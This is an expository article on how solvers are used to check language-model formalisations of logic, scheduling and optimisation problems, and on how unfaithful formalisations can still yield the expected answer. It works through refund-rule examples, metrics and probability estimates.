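# Solver-based checking of model outputs, and wrong formalisations that give the right answer

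## How a solver is used to check a model's output

A language model can work through a logic problem in prose, or it can translate the problem into formulas and leave the deduction to a separate program called a solver. The formulas or solver code that the model writes are a *formalisation* of the problem. The solver applies fixed rules of inference, so its conclusions follow from the formalisation. Researchers compare the solver's result with a known answer, and when the two match, they often conclude that the model translated the problem correctly. They use this check on logic puzzles, law-school admission questions, school arithmetic, timetables, and planning problems from logistics and manufacturing.

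### From text to answer

Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, discuss a small problem that shows the steps. The text has two premises: a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read the book *Walden*. The question is whether Harry gains knowledge. The model rewrites the text in first-order logic, a formal language with names for objects, predicates for their properties and relations, and the quantifiers "all" and "some". A complete version contains one rule and three facts:

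```
all x, all y: Person(x) and Book(y) and Reads(x, y) -> Gains(x, Knowledge)
Person(Harry)
Book(Walden)
Reads(Harry, Walden)
```

The solver must then determine whether Gains(Harry, Knowledge) follows from these formulas. This question is called the *query*. The solver substitutes Harry for x and Walden for y, finds all three conditions of the rule among the facts, and returns True. The last step of the pipeline converts that value into an English answer or an option letter.

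The translation that Olausson and colleagues print is shorter, with the rule and the fact that Harry reads *Walden*. It omits that Harry is a person, which a reader would infer from common sense, and that *Walden* is a book, which is explicit in the text. Prover9, the theorem prover in their system, returned Uncertain. This was the correct result for those formulas, because they don't establish that Harry is a person.

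*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) states that the solver's answer is guaranteed to be correct for the formulas it received, but that this guarantee extends to the original problem only if the formulas match the text. A formalisation that matches is *faithful*, which means that it has the same meaning as the source text under at least one reasonable reading. The solver receives only the formulas, so it cannot check whether they are faithful.

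The method took its present shape in 2023. In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) split the work into translation, solving and interpretation, and chose a solver for each type of problem: Prover9 for first-order logic, Z3 for law-school admission questions, and two other tools for rule-based deduction and ordering puzzles. Ye and colleagues used Z3 alone for a wider range of tasks, including arithmetic. Olausson and colleagues sampled ten translations of each problem and took a majority vote over the prover's results. All three groups mainly wanted higher accuracy, because the models of the time made mistakes in long deductions. On ProofWriter, a synthetic benchmark of facts and rules, Olausson and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy fell as the proofs grew longer under every prompting method they tried, but stayed close to the maximum when Prover9 did the deduction.

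Accuracy has become a weaker reason to use a solver. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the model Kimi K2.5 on AR-LSAT, a set of analytical reasoning questions from the US Law School Admission Test. The model scored 95.65% by reasoning in prose and 95.43% with a solver. For a model that strong, the better reason to use a solver is to have explicit formulas that a person can read and a program can test.

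### What the solver decides

Most of these systems rely on checking whether a set of formulas can all be true together. If some situation makes them all true, the set is satisfiable. Z3 is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that checks this for logical and arithmetical constraints. Microsoft's *Basic Commands*, a page of the Z3 guide, explains that the command check-sat returns "sat" if the formulas are satisfiable, "unsat" if they are not, and "unknown" if Z3 cannot determine which. In one example there, the constraints x + y = 10 and x + 2y = 20 on whole numbers x and y are satisfiable (x = 0, y = 10). In another, 3x + y = 10 and 2x + 2y = 21 are unsatisfiable, because 2x + 2y is always even when x and y are whole numbers.

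Premises *entail* a conclusion if the conclusion holds in every situation in which all the premises hold. To check this without going through the situations one by one, a solver adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and looks for a situation that satisfies the whole set. Such a situation would be a counterexample, since the premises would be true and the conclusion false. If none exists, the set is unsatisfiable and the premises entail the conclusion. Lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics give this as an exact equivalence, so a program that detects unsatisfiability can serve as a theorem prover. For formulas built from n simple true-or-false statements, it is enough to check 2ⁿ combinations of truth values. First-order logic has no such finite list in general, and Prover9 instead derives consequences from the formulas until it reaches a contradiction.

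In Harry's case, the solver adds "Harry does not gain knowledge". This contradicts the complete formalisation but not the shorter one, which allows for the possibility that Harry is not a person and can read *Walden* without gaining knowledge.

Many benchmarks use three labels, and two solver calls are enough to assign them. Call the premises P and the conclusion C.

| P with not-C | P with C | Label |
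|---|---|---|
| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | True: P entails C |
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | False: P entails not-C |
| satisfiable | satisfiable | Unknown: P entails neither |
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | none: the premises contradict one another |

Some datasets write "Uncertain" for Unknown. This label means that the premises leave the conclusion open, and it is easy to confuse with Z3's "unknown", which means that the solver could not reach an answer. A pipeline that treats the two as the same will sometimes mark a formalisation correct because Z3's search failed.

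A solver can also look for the best solution instead of any solution. Microsoft's *Arithmetical Optimization*, from the same guide, describes commands that make Z3 maximise or minimise a quantity. Given whole numbers with x < 2 and y − x < 1, the largest possible x + y is 2, at x = y = 1. The solver optimises only under the constraints in the code, so without the constraint on y, x + y has no largest value.

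### What counts as an answer

The *answer space*, the set of answers that a query can have, differs a good deal from one benchmark to another.

| Task | What the solver must settle | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | whether the premises entail a statement, its negation or neither | three labels |
| PrOntoQA (synthetic deduction) | whether the premises entail a statement or its negation | two labels |
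| AR-LSAT | which option stands in the required relation to the premises | five options |
| GSM (school arithmetic) | the value of one quantity | a number |
| Calendar scheduling | a meeting time that suits everyone | a start and an end hour |
| Trip planning | a city for each day | a full itinerary |

AR-LSAT questions differ in how the correct option must relate to the premises, and Ni and colleagues give a solver test for each relation. An option "must be true" if the premises entail it, and "must be false" if they entail its negation. It "could be true" if the premises and the option are satisfiable together, and "could be false" if the premises and the option's negation are. A translation can therefore get every premise right and still fail if the wrong test is applied to the options.

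For numerical answers, Ye and colleagues require a value that is the same in every solution of the constraints. For example, if x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, then x − 2 must be 0. Their system also recognises two kinds of faulty formalisation and can decline to answer in either case. The constraints may conflict, as x = y + 1 and y = x + 1 do, or they may have many solutions that leave the answer ambiguous, as x = y + 1 and x > 0 do.

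Schedules and itineraries need a different comparison, since several may be equally good. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) wrote out by hand the constraints of 100 problems in each of three scheduling and planning domains. They accepted any plan that satisfied all of a problem's constraints.

### Four properties of a formalisation

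When a formalisation passes a solver check, its code runs, the solver finishes, and the answer matches the expected one. The check does not test whether the formalisation is faithful to the text.

When code fails to run, the cause is usually a syntax error. Olausson and colleagues found syntax errors in 13% of GPT-4's translations and 38% of those by StarCoder+, a much smaller model. Typically the model had used one symbol in two incompatible ways, such as "Summer" as a property in one formula and an object in another. Even when the code runs, the solver may time out or, in Z3's case, return "unknown". If the solver does give an answer, it may be wrong.

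A mismatch does not prove that the formalisation is wrong, because the expected answer may be wrong. Olausson and colleagues dropped 22 of the 204 validation problems in FOLIO, a benchmark that experts wrote by hand, because they found errors in them.

Two metrics dominate the literature. Ni and colleagues define them as follows, where N is the number of problems, e is 1 for a problem if the system produces a valid program for it and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 if the resulting answer matches:

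```
execution rate       = (sum of e) / N
executable accuracy  = (sum of e × c) / (sum of e)
```

A program is valid if it runs without error within a time limit and, in systems that discard contradictory or ambiguous programs, is neither of these. Execution rate is the share of problems that get a valid program, and executable accuracy is the share of valid programs that give the correct answer. Multiplying the two gives the share of all problems that the solver route gets right. With GPT-4 on AR-LSAT, Logic-LM had an execution rate of 32.6% and an executable accuracy of 60.0%, so the solver route got 19.6% of all problems right. Pan and colleagues report a higher score of 43.04% for the whole system because it falls back on prose reasoning whenever the code fails. More than half of the system's correct answers therefore came from prose reasoning without a solver.

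Neither metric compares the formulas with the text. Pan and colleagues say that execution rate reflects only grammar, but they offer executable accuracy as a measure of *semantic* correctness. That metric counts only answers, so whether the formulas capture the text's meaning has to be inferred. When they sent the solver's error messages back to GPT-4 so that it could revise its code, the execution rate on FOLIO rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, but executable accuracy fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. They note that a valid formula can still misrepresent the problem.

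Amonkar and colleagues reached a similar result with newer models. They sorted outcomes into errors, no plan, wrong plan and correct plan, and let the models revise their programs when they got an error or no plan. Revision removed most of these two outcomes but could not fix wrong plans, because nothing in the solver's output marks them as wrong. The researchers read a sample of the faulty programs and found that most had a constraint the model had written incorrectly, such as a time window that closed at 16:00 instead of 18:00. Z3 will solve the problem with the shorter window without reporting an error.

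Optimisation gives the clearest count of how often a model's output has some of these properties but not others. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 6,171 programs, written by 11 language models for 561 tasks, by running them with the commercial solver Gurobi. A program counted as correct if Gurobi reported an optimum and the optimal value matched a verified reference value to within one part in a million.

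| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| Optimum reported, value correct | 4,264 |
| Optimum reported, value wrong | 338 |
| No program, an error, or no optimum | 1,569 |

Of the 4,602 programs that reported an optimum, 338 (7.3%) had the wrong value. Gurobi had solved each of the 338 correctly as written, but as Li and colleagues point out, the model that Gurobi receives may lack constraints that the task requires. These errors are frequent enough to change a ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 had more reported optima than GPT-5.5 (478 against 470) but fewer correct values (442 against 447). Comparing values caught these errors, but a program that omits a constraint with no effect on the optimum would still be counted among the 4,264 with the correct value.

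### Scoring, choosing and training

Most of the figures above come from scoring. Researchers run a system on a benchmark with known answers and report how often it matches.

A system can also use the solver to choose among several candidate formalisations of a problem without knowing the expected answer. Olausson and colleagues take the most common answer among the candidates. Ni and colleagues first discard every candidate under which no option, or more than one, fits the question, reasoning that a proper exam question has exactly one right answer. They then take the most common answer among the rest. With 20 candidates per problem from GPT-4, this filter raised accuracy on AR-LSAT from 45.13% to 78.43%. It made almost no difference on three easier benchmarks, where accuracy was already above 98%. The filter removes contradictory or ambiguous formalisations, but it keeps a wrong one if exactly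 one option fits, and that answer is still counted.

The third use is in training by reinforcement learning, where a language model produces many attempts and an automatic score, the reward, determines which kinds of attempt become more likely. Li and colleagues cite solver-informed reinforcement learning, a 2025 method by Yitian Chen and colleagues for optimisation problems. It bases the reward on whether the code runs and on checks of the resulting mathematical model for each problem instance. A wrong verdict from these checks changes what the language model learns to write, rather than only distorting one number in a table as it would in scoring.

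## How a wrong formalisation can give the right answer

A solver check tests the answer to only one query, so a wrong formalisation passes whenever its error doesn't change that answer. This is an *accidental pass*. For a rule with only a few cases, we can list them all to see when this happens.

### A refund rule with 16 cases

Suppose a shop gives a refund for any defective item. It also gives one for an item that the customer returns within the time limit and unopened, as long as it is not a sale item. Nobody else gets a refund. In symbols:

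```
G <-> D or (W and U and not S)
```

G means that a refund is due, D that the item is defective, W that it came back within the time limit, U that it is unopened, and S that it is a sale item. The double arrow means "if and only if". Each of the four conditions can hold or fail, so there are 2⁴ = 16 cases. A refund is due in the eight cases where the item is defective, and in the one case where it is not defective but meets all three other conditions, which makes nine in total.

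The formalisation of one customer's problem consists of this rule and the facts of the case, and the query is whether G follows. According to Kuhn (1998), *Fault Classes and Error Detection in Specification Based Testing*, a test of this kind finds an error exactly when the correct and faulty formulas have different truth values in the case tested. Comparing the two formulas in all 16 cases therefore shows how many can expose an error.

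| Error | Faulty condition for G | Cases changed | A case that exposes it | Correct answer | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not S" omitted | D or (W and U) | 1 | sound, in time, unopened, sale item | no refund | refund |
| "W or U" for "W and U" | D or ((W or U) and not S) | 2 | sound, in time, opened, not a sale item | no refund | refund |
| U required for defective items too | (D and U) or (W and U and not S) | 4 | defective, in time, opened, not a sale item | refund | no refund |
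| the last two errors together | (D and U) or ((W or U) and not S) | 5 | defective, late, opened, not a sale item | refund | no refund |

Omitting the constraint changes the decision in only one case, a sound item that is on sale, unopened and returned in time. The wrong connective changes the decision for sound items that are not on sale and meet exactly one of the conditions W and U. The third error is an example of *over-constraining*, which means adding or tightening a requirement. It denies a refund for every defective item that the customer has opened, whether or not the item was late or on sale, so it changes four cases.

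All four faulty versions correctly give a refund in the most obvious query, where the item is sound, in time, unopened and not a sale item. The number of cases an error changes is a poor guide to how much it matters in practice. A shop that sells mostly discounted goods might meet the one case changed by the omission every day.

### Errors that cancel

On its own, the second error changes the decision in two cases, and the third changes it in four others. Together they change only five. The exception is a defective item that the customer opened, returned in time and did not buy in a sale. The correct rule gives a refund because the item is defective. The third error, the over-constrained rule, refuses it because the item is open. When the second error also replaces "and" with "or", the faulty rule gives the refund because the item came back in time and was not on sale. The decision is right,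 but it no longer depends on the defect. A query about this case therefore reveals the third error only when the second is absent.

Software testers call this fault masking. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce studied it in 25 software projects in *The Theory of Composite Faults* and found it rare. Tests that detected a fault on its own still detected it more than 99% of the time when it occurred alongside another. That result doesn't carry over easily to True-or-False queries. Their theory puts the share of tests that still detect the fault at 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of possible outputs. For ordinary programs n is large, but for a yes-or-no answer the formula gives one half. The number of possible answers also affects how likely a single error is to leave the answer right.

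Similarly, Lau, Liu and Yu (2007) report in *Detecting double faults on term and literal in boolean expressions* that some sets of tests designed for single faults are not guaranteed to find every pair of faults in the literals of a logical formula, which are single conditions or their negations. In the refund rule, five of the 16 cases still expose the two errors, so a second query might find what the first one missed. If two errors cancelled in all 16 cases, the formula would be equivalent to the correct one, and the formalisation would be faithful even if the model had written it oddly.

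### Weaker and stronger premises

Listing every case is impractical for most problems, but how an error changes the premises shows which answers it can affect. One set of premises is weaker than another if it allows every situation the other allows and some more, and stronger if it allows only some of the situations the other allows.

The rules follow from monotonicity, a property of classical logic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) states it, whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set that contains them. This is because extra premises can only rule out situations, and the conclusion holds in all those that remain.

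It helps to write the refund rule as three one-way rules, which together mean the same as the original:

```
R1:  D -> G
R2:  W and U and not S -> G
R3:  G -> D or (W and U and not S)
```

If the model omits R3, the "only if" half, nothing rules out a refund for a non-defective, unopened sale item brought back in time. The solver therefore returns Unknown, although the correct answer is False. For a defective item, the solver still returns the correct answer, True, because R1 alone proves it.

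If the model keeps R3 but omits R1, the answer for a defective item that was returned late changes from True to Unknown. The answer for a defective item that is unopened, returned in time and not on sale is still True, because R2 provides a second proof. Omitting a premise therefore changes a True or False answer only if every proof of that answer needs the premise.

Weakening the premises never changes an answer of Unknown. If the customer's problem says only that the item was unopened and returned in time, the three rules don't determine whether a refund is due, because the item may or may not be on sale. Fewer rules can't determine it either. Weakening also can't turn True into False. If the weaker premises entailed that no refund was due, the original premises would entail it too, and they would be inconsistent because they already entail that a refund is due.

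The pattern is reversed for stronger premises. Suppose the model adds a premise, absent from the text, that the item is not a sale item. As long as the premises remain consistent, a True or False answer stays the same because the old proof still works. Only an Unknown answer can change. In the problem that mentions only an unopened item returned in time, the added premise completes the condition of R2, so the answer changes from Unknown to True. A benchmark in which every expected answer is True or False therefore cannot expose an added premise that leaves the formalisation consistent.

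*Know Your Limits* (2026), which tests language models on legal reasoning, describes formalisations in which models added axioms with no basis in the source text, such as ones about survival obligations or harm. The task's labels, Entailment, Contradiction and Neutral, correspond to True, False and Unknown. By the rule above, consistent additions like these can produce a wrong label only where the right one is Neutral.

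However, an omission does not always weaken the premises. If the model deletes "not S" from R2, the new rule guarantees a refund to more customers, so it is stronger than the old one. Deleting the same words from the original two-way rule makes it neither weaker nor stronger. The four conditions and the decision G have 32 possible combinations of truth values. A complete definition of G allows exactly one decision for each of the 16 combinations of conditions, so the correct rule and every faulty version in the table each allow 16 of the 32. Two different sets of the same size cannot contain one another, so none of these rules is stronger than another. Because each definition is complete, the errors in the table change "refund" to "no refund" or the reverse, never to Unknown.

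All of this assumes classical entailment. Some systems instead use the closed-world assumption, under which a statement counts as false if the premises do not prove it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a travel agent who finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in a database and tells the client that there is none. Under this assumption, omitting R3 has no effect on the refund decisions, because any refund that R1 and R2 do not prove is refused by default. Omitting R1 becomes easier to notice, because the answer for a defective item returned late changes directly from True to False.

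### Possible options, plans and optima

Many solver checks test something other than whether the premises entail a conclusion. In a law-school question, for example, the task may be to find which option *could* be true. Weaker premises allow more situations, so possible options stay possible, but an impossible one may become possible. Stronger premises keep impossible options impossible and may rule out one that the text allows.

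Multiple choice adds some protection, because the system tests every option. In a question about what *must* be true, an invented premise cannot stop the right option from following, but it may make a second option follow too. A system that requires exactly one option to follow will then reject the formalisation. If no other option follows, the formalisation passes despite the invented premise.

A schedule or itinerary that satisfies constraints tighter than the true ones also satisfies the true ones. A program whose only fault is over-constraining therefore finds either an acceptable plan or none. For example, if the program closes a person's time window at 16:00 instead of 18:00, it still finds an acceptable plan as long as there is a valid one that ends the meeting by 16:00. Omitting a constraint never prevents the solver from finding a plan, but the plan may break that constraint. If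 the plan happens to satisfy it, the program passes.

In an optimisation problem, the answer being compared is a number, the best value that any permitted solution can reach. Lecture notes by Bricker (2000) define a *relaxation* of a problem as a version whose permitted solutions include all the original ones and whose objective is at least as favourable on each of them. Common ways to make one include dropping constraints and allowing fractions where the original requires whole numbers. The best value of a relaxation cannot be worse than that of the original. If the only change is a dropped constraint, the two values are equal exactly when at least one best solution of the relaxed problem satisfies that constraint.

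In the earlier example, x and y are whole numbers with x < 2 and y − x < 1, and the largest x + y is 2. If the text also limits y to at most 5 and the model omits this limit, the maximum is still 2, at x = y = 1, and the program passes. If the first limit changes to x < 10, the correct maximum is 14, at x = 9 and y = 5, but the faulty program returns 18.

A constraint that holds with room to spare at the best solution is *nonbinding*. In linear programming, where quantities may be fractional and all relations are linear, such a constraint can be added or removed without changing the optimum. *Techniques for Removing Nonbinding Constraints and Extraneous Variables from Linear Programming Problems* notes that analysts tend to include nonbinding constraints because they fear leaving out necessary ones. In whole-number problems, removing a nonbinding constraint can change the optimum. If x is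 a whole number and 2x ≤ 5, the largest x is 2 and the constraint has one unit to spare, but without it x has no maximum.

*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of errors in optimisation programs written by language models, draws the same conclusion for scoring. A program can match the reference value while it omits a nonbinding constraint or treats a whole-number quantity as continuous, so a match is evidence about one instance only. The paper also gives the example of a model that translates "exactly two" as "at most two". If the objective rewards choosing as many items as possible, the solver will choose two anyway, so the error will not change the value.

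The table collects the rules. It assumes that the correct premises are consistent.

| Correct result | With weaker premises | With stronger, still consistent premises |
|---|---|---|
| True or False | the same, or Unknown | the same |
| Unknown | the same | the same, or True or False |
| an option is possible | the same | the same, or impossible |
| an option is impossible | the same, or possible | the same |
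| lowest cost | the same or lower | the same or higher |

### Wrong connectives

A *flipped connective* is a wrong logical link, such as "or" in place of "and", or an implication written backwards. Its effect depends on where it appears in the formalisation.

| Text | Formula written by the model | Effect on the premises |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A or B | weaker |
| A or B | A and B | stronger |
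| if A and B, then C | (A or B) -> C | stronger |
| B only if C | C -> B | neither |

The first and third rows contain the same mistake with opposite effects. As a separate premise, "A or B" is weaker than "A and B". As the condition of a rule, "A or B" is easier to meet, so the rule applies more often and the premises as a whole are stronger.

The last row is a common error among students. Killich, Vehlken and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs*, illustrate it with the sentence "Anna goes to the cinema, but Bob only goes if Celine does." The correct formula is A ∧ (B → C), where ∧ means "and", but students often write A ∧ (C → B). Whether the error shows depends entirely on the query:

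| Added fact | Query | Correct answer | Answer with the arrow reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Does Anna go? | True | True |
| Bob goes | Does Celine go? | True | Unknown |
| Celine goes | Does Bob go? | Unknown | True |

The first query does not use the faulty part. The other two show that a reversed implication can both remove conclusions and add them, so it can change any of the three labels.

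Killich and colleagues count 334 pairs (5.47%) in which a student used "or" where "and" was right, in a collection of 6,106 pairs of incorrect and correct student formulas in propositional logic. The collection contains only incorrect attempts by people, so the 5.47% is a share of students' mistakes and does not give an error rate for language models.

### Contradictory premises

The rules for stronger premises hold only when the premises are consistent. If the premises contradict one another, any conclusion follows in classical logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. No situation satisfies contradictory premises, so the solver never finds a counterexample and reports every conclusion as proved. A conclusion proved only for this reason is a *vacuous result*.

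The refund rules can produce a contradiction. Suppose the model deletes "not S" from R2 but keeps it in R3, and the customer returns a sound, unopened sale item in time. R2 now proves that a refund is due, and R3 proves that it is not. The correct answer is False. A program that first tries to prove the refund will return True, while one that first tries to prove the opposite will return False and pass the check. The two programs differ only in the order of these tests. The formulas may be consistent for other customers, because the contradiction arises only when these facts are added.

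Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, found this effect in a working system. A language model first proposes a verdict on a statement and a step-by-step proof. If the verdict is Uncertain, Prover9 tries to prove the statement, and then its negation, from the formalised premises and the steps it has already verified. Across five models and four benchmarks, this second attempt changed the verdict 378 times, and 52 of the changes were wrong. Using Z3, Canoğlu and Qara found contradictory premises in 41 of those 52. All 41 verdicts had become True, because the system tries the statement before its negation. The expected answer was False in 28 of them and Uncertain in 13.

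Contradictory premises also led to 28 changes that counted as correct only because the expected answer happened to be True. A simple precaution would be to leave the verdict unchanged whenever the premises contradict one another. On ProverQA, the benchmark with most of these cases, that would raise the share of correct changes from 78.4% to 96.4%. But it would also lower the system's accuracy by 1.5 points, because 27 of the vacuous results there matched the expected answer.

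One cause was the model's reading of "either ... or", which ProverQA uses to mean one or the other but not both. In 17 of the 69 vacuous changes, the model had formalised such a premise with an "or" that also allows both. In one problem, anyone who either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults can express themselves. The other premises establish that Michelle thinks outside the box and that she cannot express herself. If "or" allows both, these facts contradict the rule. If it excludes both, there is no contradiction, because Michelle also brings joy to adults and so the rule does not apply to her. The correct premises entail that Michelle is not creative, but the system answered that she is. The misreading strengthened the premises until they contradicted one another because it was in the condition of a rule. It would have weakened the formalisation if the "either ... or" had been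 a separate premise.

In 13 of the 69 changes, the contradiction came from an intermediate step. Some of these steps were remarks about the proof, such as "Cannot conclude Charlie is nice", which the model translated into a formula that is always false.

The choice of number type can cause a contradiction too. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests whether models translate mathematical reasoning faithfully, including steps that the researchers deliberately made wrong. One problem assumes a real number x with 3ˣ = 5, from which it follows that 3ˣ⁺² = 45. The researchers changed 45 to 51. The formalisation made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. The assumption was therefore contradictory, so the false equation had a valid proof. In another example, an incorrect equation became provable without a contradiction. In natural-number division, the proof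 language Lean rounds 1/k down to 0 for every k above 1, so both sides of the equation became 0.

Testing both a statement and its negation reveals a contradiction in the premises, because neither can then be satisfied. The procedure in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) returns an error in that case instead of a label. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models to query Z3, describes a model that ran both tests without a fixed rule for labels requiring it. The question was whether Rockie is a turtle, and the premises left it open. The model added axioms stating that certain categories do not overlap, and Z3 then could not satisfy the negation. That test alone would have given the answer True. The model also tested the statement itself, found it unsatisfiable too, checked the enlarged premises alone, and discovered the contradiction. It went back to the original premises and answered Uncertain.

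Contradictions are easier to notice when the query asks for a plan or an optimum, because the solver then reports that no solution exists. This matches the expected result only if the problem itself has no solution.

### What failed programs can and cannot reveal

Researchers have mostly studied the errors models make by examining programs that failed. Amonkar and colleagues read a sample of 80 such programs, five for each combination of four problem types, two models (Qwen3 and GPT-5) and two kinds of code (ordinary Python and Z3). Each program had either found no plan or returned a wrong one. The annotators classified the causes as missing constraints, wrongly defined constraints, or wrong definitions or uses of the solver. Wrongly defined constraints made up most of the errors overall and 95% of those for Qwen3, and the other two groups were much less common. This count fits poorly with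 the paper's introduction, in which Amonkar and colleagues attribute the models' weak results largely to missing constraints and faulty logic.

The sample cannot show how common each error is among programs that pass. A program with a missing constraint enters the sample only if its plan breaks that constraint, and a program with an over-tight constraint enters only if no plan is left. The others count as correct, so nobody annotated them. Omissions may be rare in these models' programs, or common but often harmless to the answer, and the 80 failures are consistent with either. There is some evidence for the second possibility from ordinary software. Kuhn cites an investigation of bug reports on Usenet, an early internet discussion system, in which about half of the faults were omissions. Only an audit of programs with correct answers can settle the question for formalisations, and several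 groups have since carried one out.

Even a flawless check of the reasoning can miss some errors. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a system that rewrites a model's solution as a series of states, with a justification for each change between them. Language models then judge each step. Their proposition on unobservable errors is that no verifier working from this record alone can detect an error that leaves every state and every justification check unchanged. For example, the initial state may record the problem's "at most" as "at least", and each later step may still follow correctly from it. A separate judge compares the initial state with the problem text, but Saldivar and Slivinski accept that it can miss subtle misreadings and point out that formal verification in systems such as Lean has the same weakness.

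They also separate two ways of missing an error. In an *exposure failure*, the record contains nothing that a correct verifier would reject. In a *judge failure*, the error is visible but the judge overlooks it. The probability of a miss is the sum of the two:

```
P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(judge misses it, given that it is exposed)
```

A solver check compares two answers mechanically, so if the expected answer is right, the second term is close to zero and nearly all misses are exposure failures. One advantage over a verifier that works from the record alone is that the expected answer comes from outside the formalisation. Suppose the refund policy allows returns after at most 30 days and the model writes "at least 30 days". A query about an otherwise eligible item returned on day 10 exposes the error, but a query about the same item returned on day 30 does not, because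 30 satisfies both conditions.

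## Why few possible answers make accidental passes likelier

An unfaithful formalisation can pass a solver check in two ways. The first is that the solver's answer depends only on correct formulas, so the error doesn't affect it. In the refund example, leaving out the condition about sale items has no effect on any query about a defective item. The second is that the answer does depend on the error but matches the expected one by coincidence, as with the two errors that cancel out for one kind of opened, defective item.

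When there are more possible answers, a faulty derivation is less likely to reach the right one by coincidence, because there are more wrong answers it could end on. The number of possible answers has no direct effect on errors that the derivation doesn't touch.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that a share f of a model's formalisations is faithful and that an unfaithful one passes with probability a. Suppose also that every faithful one passes, which requires a correct expected answer and a solver that finishes. Out of 1,000 formalisations with f = 0.7, the 700 faithful ones pass, and so do 300 × a of the others. In general:

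```
share of passes that are faithful = f / (f + (1 - f) × a)
```

If every error affected the answer, and the result were equally likely to be any of k answers, a would be 1/k. To allow for untouched errors, let u be the share of unfaithful formalisations whose error the query does not touch. Then:

```
a = u + (1 - u) / k
```

The table gives the share of passes that are faithful when f = 0.7. The value u = 0.3 is only an illustration.

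| Possible answers | u = 0 | u = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 78% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 81% |
| 5 | 92% | 84% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 88% |

Without untouched errors, a match among 100 possible answers is almost conclusive. With them, no answer space, however large, raises the share above 88.6%.

The share of passes that come from faithful translations also depends heavily on f. With two answers and a = 1/2, that share is 95% for a model that translates 90% of problems faithfully. It falls to 46% for a model that translates only 30% faithfully, so most of that model's passes are accidental.

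### Why the chance is not one over the number of answers

Benchmarks rarely use every label equally often. If label i is the expected answer in a share pᵢ of problems, and faulty derivations end on it with probability qᵢ, the chance that a faulty derivation gives the expected answer is the sum of pᵢ × qᵢ over all labels. In a benchmark with 60% True, 20% False and 20% Unknown, faulty derivations that spread evenly over the labels match the expected answer a third of the time. If they follow the benchmark's label frequencies, they match 44% of the time, and if they always end on True, 60%. With equally frequent labels, the chance is one third in all three cases.

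That calculation assumes that wrong answers are unrelated to the right ones, but many errors make the solver more likely to return a default answer. When a formalisation loses or weakens premises, the solver tends to return Unknown, and an answer that was already Unknown never changes. Suppose that all of a model's errors weaken the premises, with f = 0.7 and u = 0.3. When the expected answer is Unknown, every unfaithful formalisation passes, so 70% of the passes are faithful, the same share as before the check. When the expected answer is True or False, an unfaithful formalisation passes only if the error leaves the answer unchanged, so 88.6% of the passes are faithful.

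The default answer varies by system. In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017) built a simple rule-based parser for true-or-false sentences. It returned True, the more common label, for any sentence it could not translate, so some of its correct answers involved no translation. For database queries, the default is an empty result. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) points out that on sparse test data many wrong queries return nothing, and all of them pass if the correct query also returns nothing.

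### What more queries buy

If a random case exposes an error with probability p, then n independent cases expose it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this to the 16 cases of the refund rule. The last column is for a tester who never draws the same case twice.

| Error | Cases that expose it | Random cases for 90% detection | The same, without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
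| omitted constraint ("not S") | 1 of 16 | 36 | 15 |
| flipped connective ("or" for "and") | 2 of 16 | 18 | 11 |
| over-constraining (U required for defective items) | 4 of 16 | 9 | 7 |

Each case exposes at most one of these errors, but three well-chosen cases expose all of them. Random testing needs many more cases because most of its queries only confirm what earlier ones showed.

Testing a formalisation on several queries also makes a pass stronger evidence that it is faithful. If an unfaithful formalisation passes each of m queries independently with probability a, it passes all of them with probability aᵐ. With two possible answers and f = 0.7, going from one query to four lowers that probability from 1/2 to 1/16 and raises the share of passing formalisations that are faithful from 82% to 97%.

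Independence is a strong assumption, because queries on the same problem often miss the same errors. A hundred queries about defective items would expose only the over-constraint, since the other two faulty rules refund every defective item, just as the correct rule does. Suppose that 30% of unfaithful formalisations contain an error that none of the queries can detect, and that the rest pass each query with probability 1/2. The probability that a formalisation is faithful is then 78% after it passes one query and 87% after four, and further queries cannot raise it above 88.6%. After the first few queries, one of a different kind is more useful than another of the same kind.

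### Spurious programs in semantic parsing

Researchers met this problem before they used large language models for translation. A semantic parser turns a question into a small program, which a computer runs on a table, database or image description to get the answer. Writing correct programs for training takes experts, but almost anyone can supply answers, so many parsers learned from questions and answers alone, by searching for programs that produced the right answer and imitating them. Researchers called a program *spurious* if it gave the right answer without expressing the question's meaning.

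Panupong Pasupat and Percy Liang noted in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (2015) that when a parser can build more complex programs, more nonsensical programs reach the right answer. Their *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (2016) gives an example with a table of race results. The question is where the last first-place finish occurred, and the answer is Thailand. A correct program finds the last row with a first place and returns its venue. One spurious program picks the first-place finish with the longest time, which was also in Thailand and took longest because it was a relay. Another subtracts one from the year in the last row, 2008, and looks up the venue for 2007.

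The possible answers here include table entries, counts and dates, so any single program is unlikely to give the right answer by chance. But the search tried so many programs that, on average, about 25,000 per question gave the right answer. On questions for which Pasupat and Liang had written a correct program by hand, an average of about 3,000 programs were equivalent to it.

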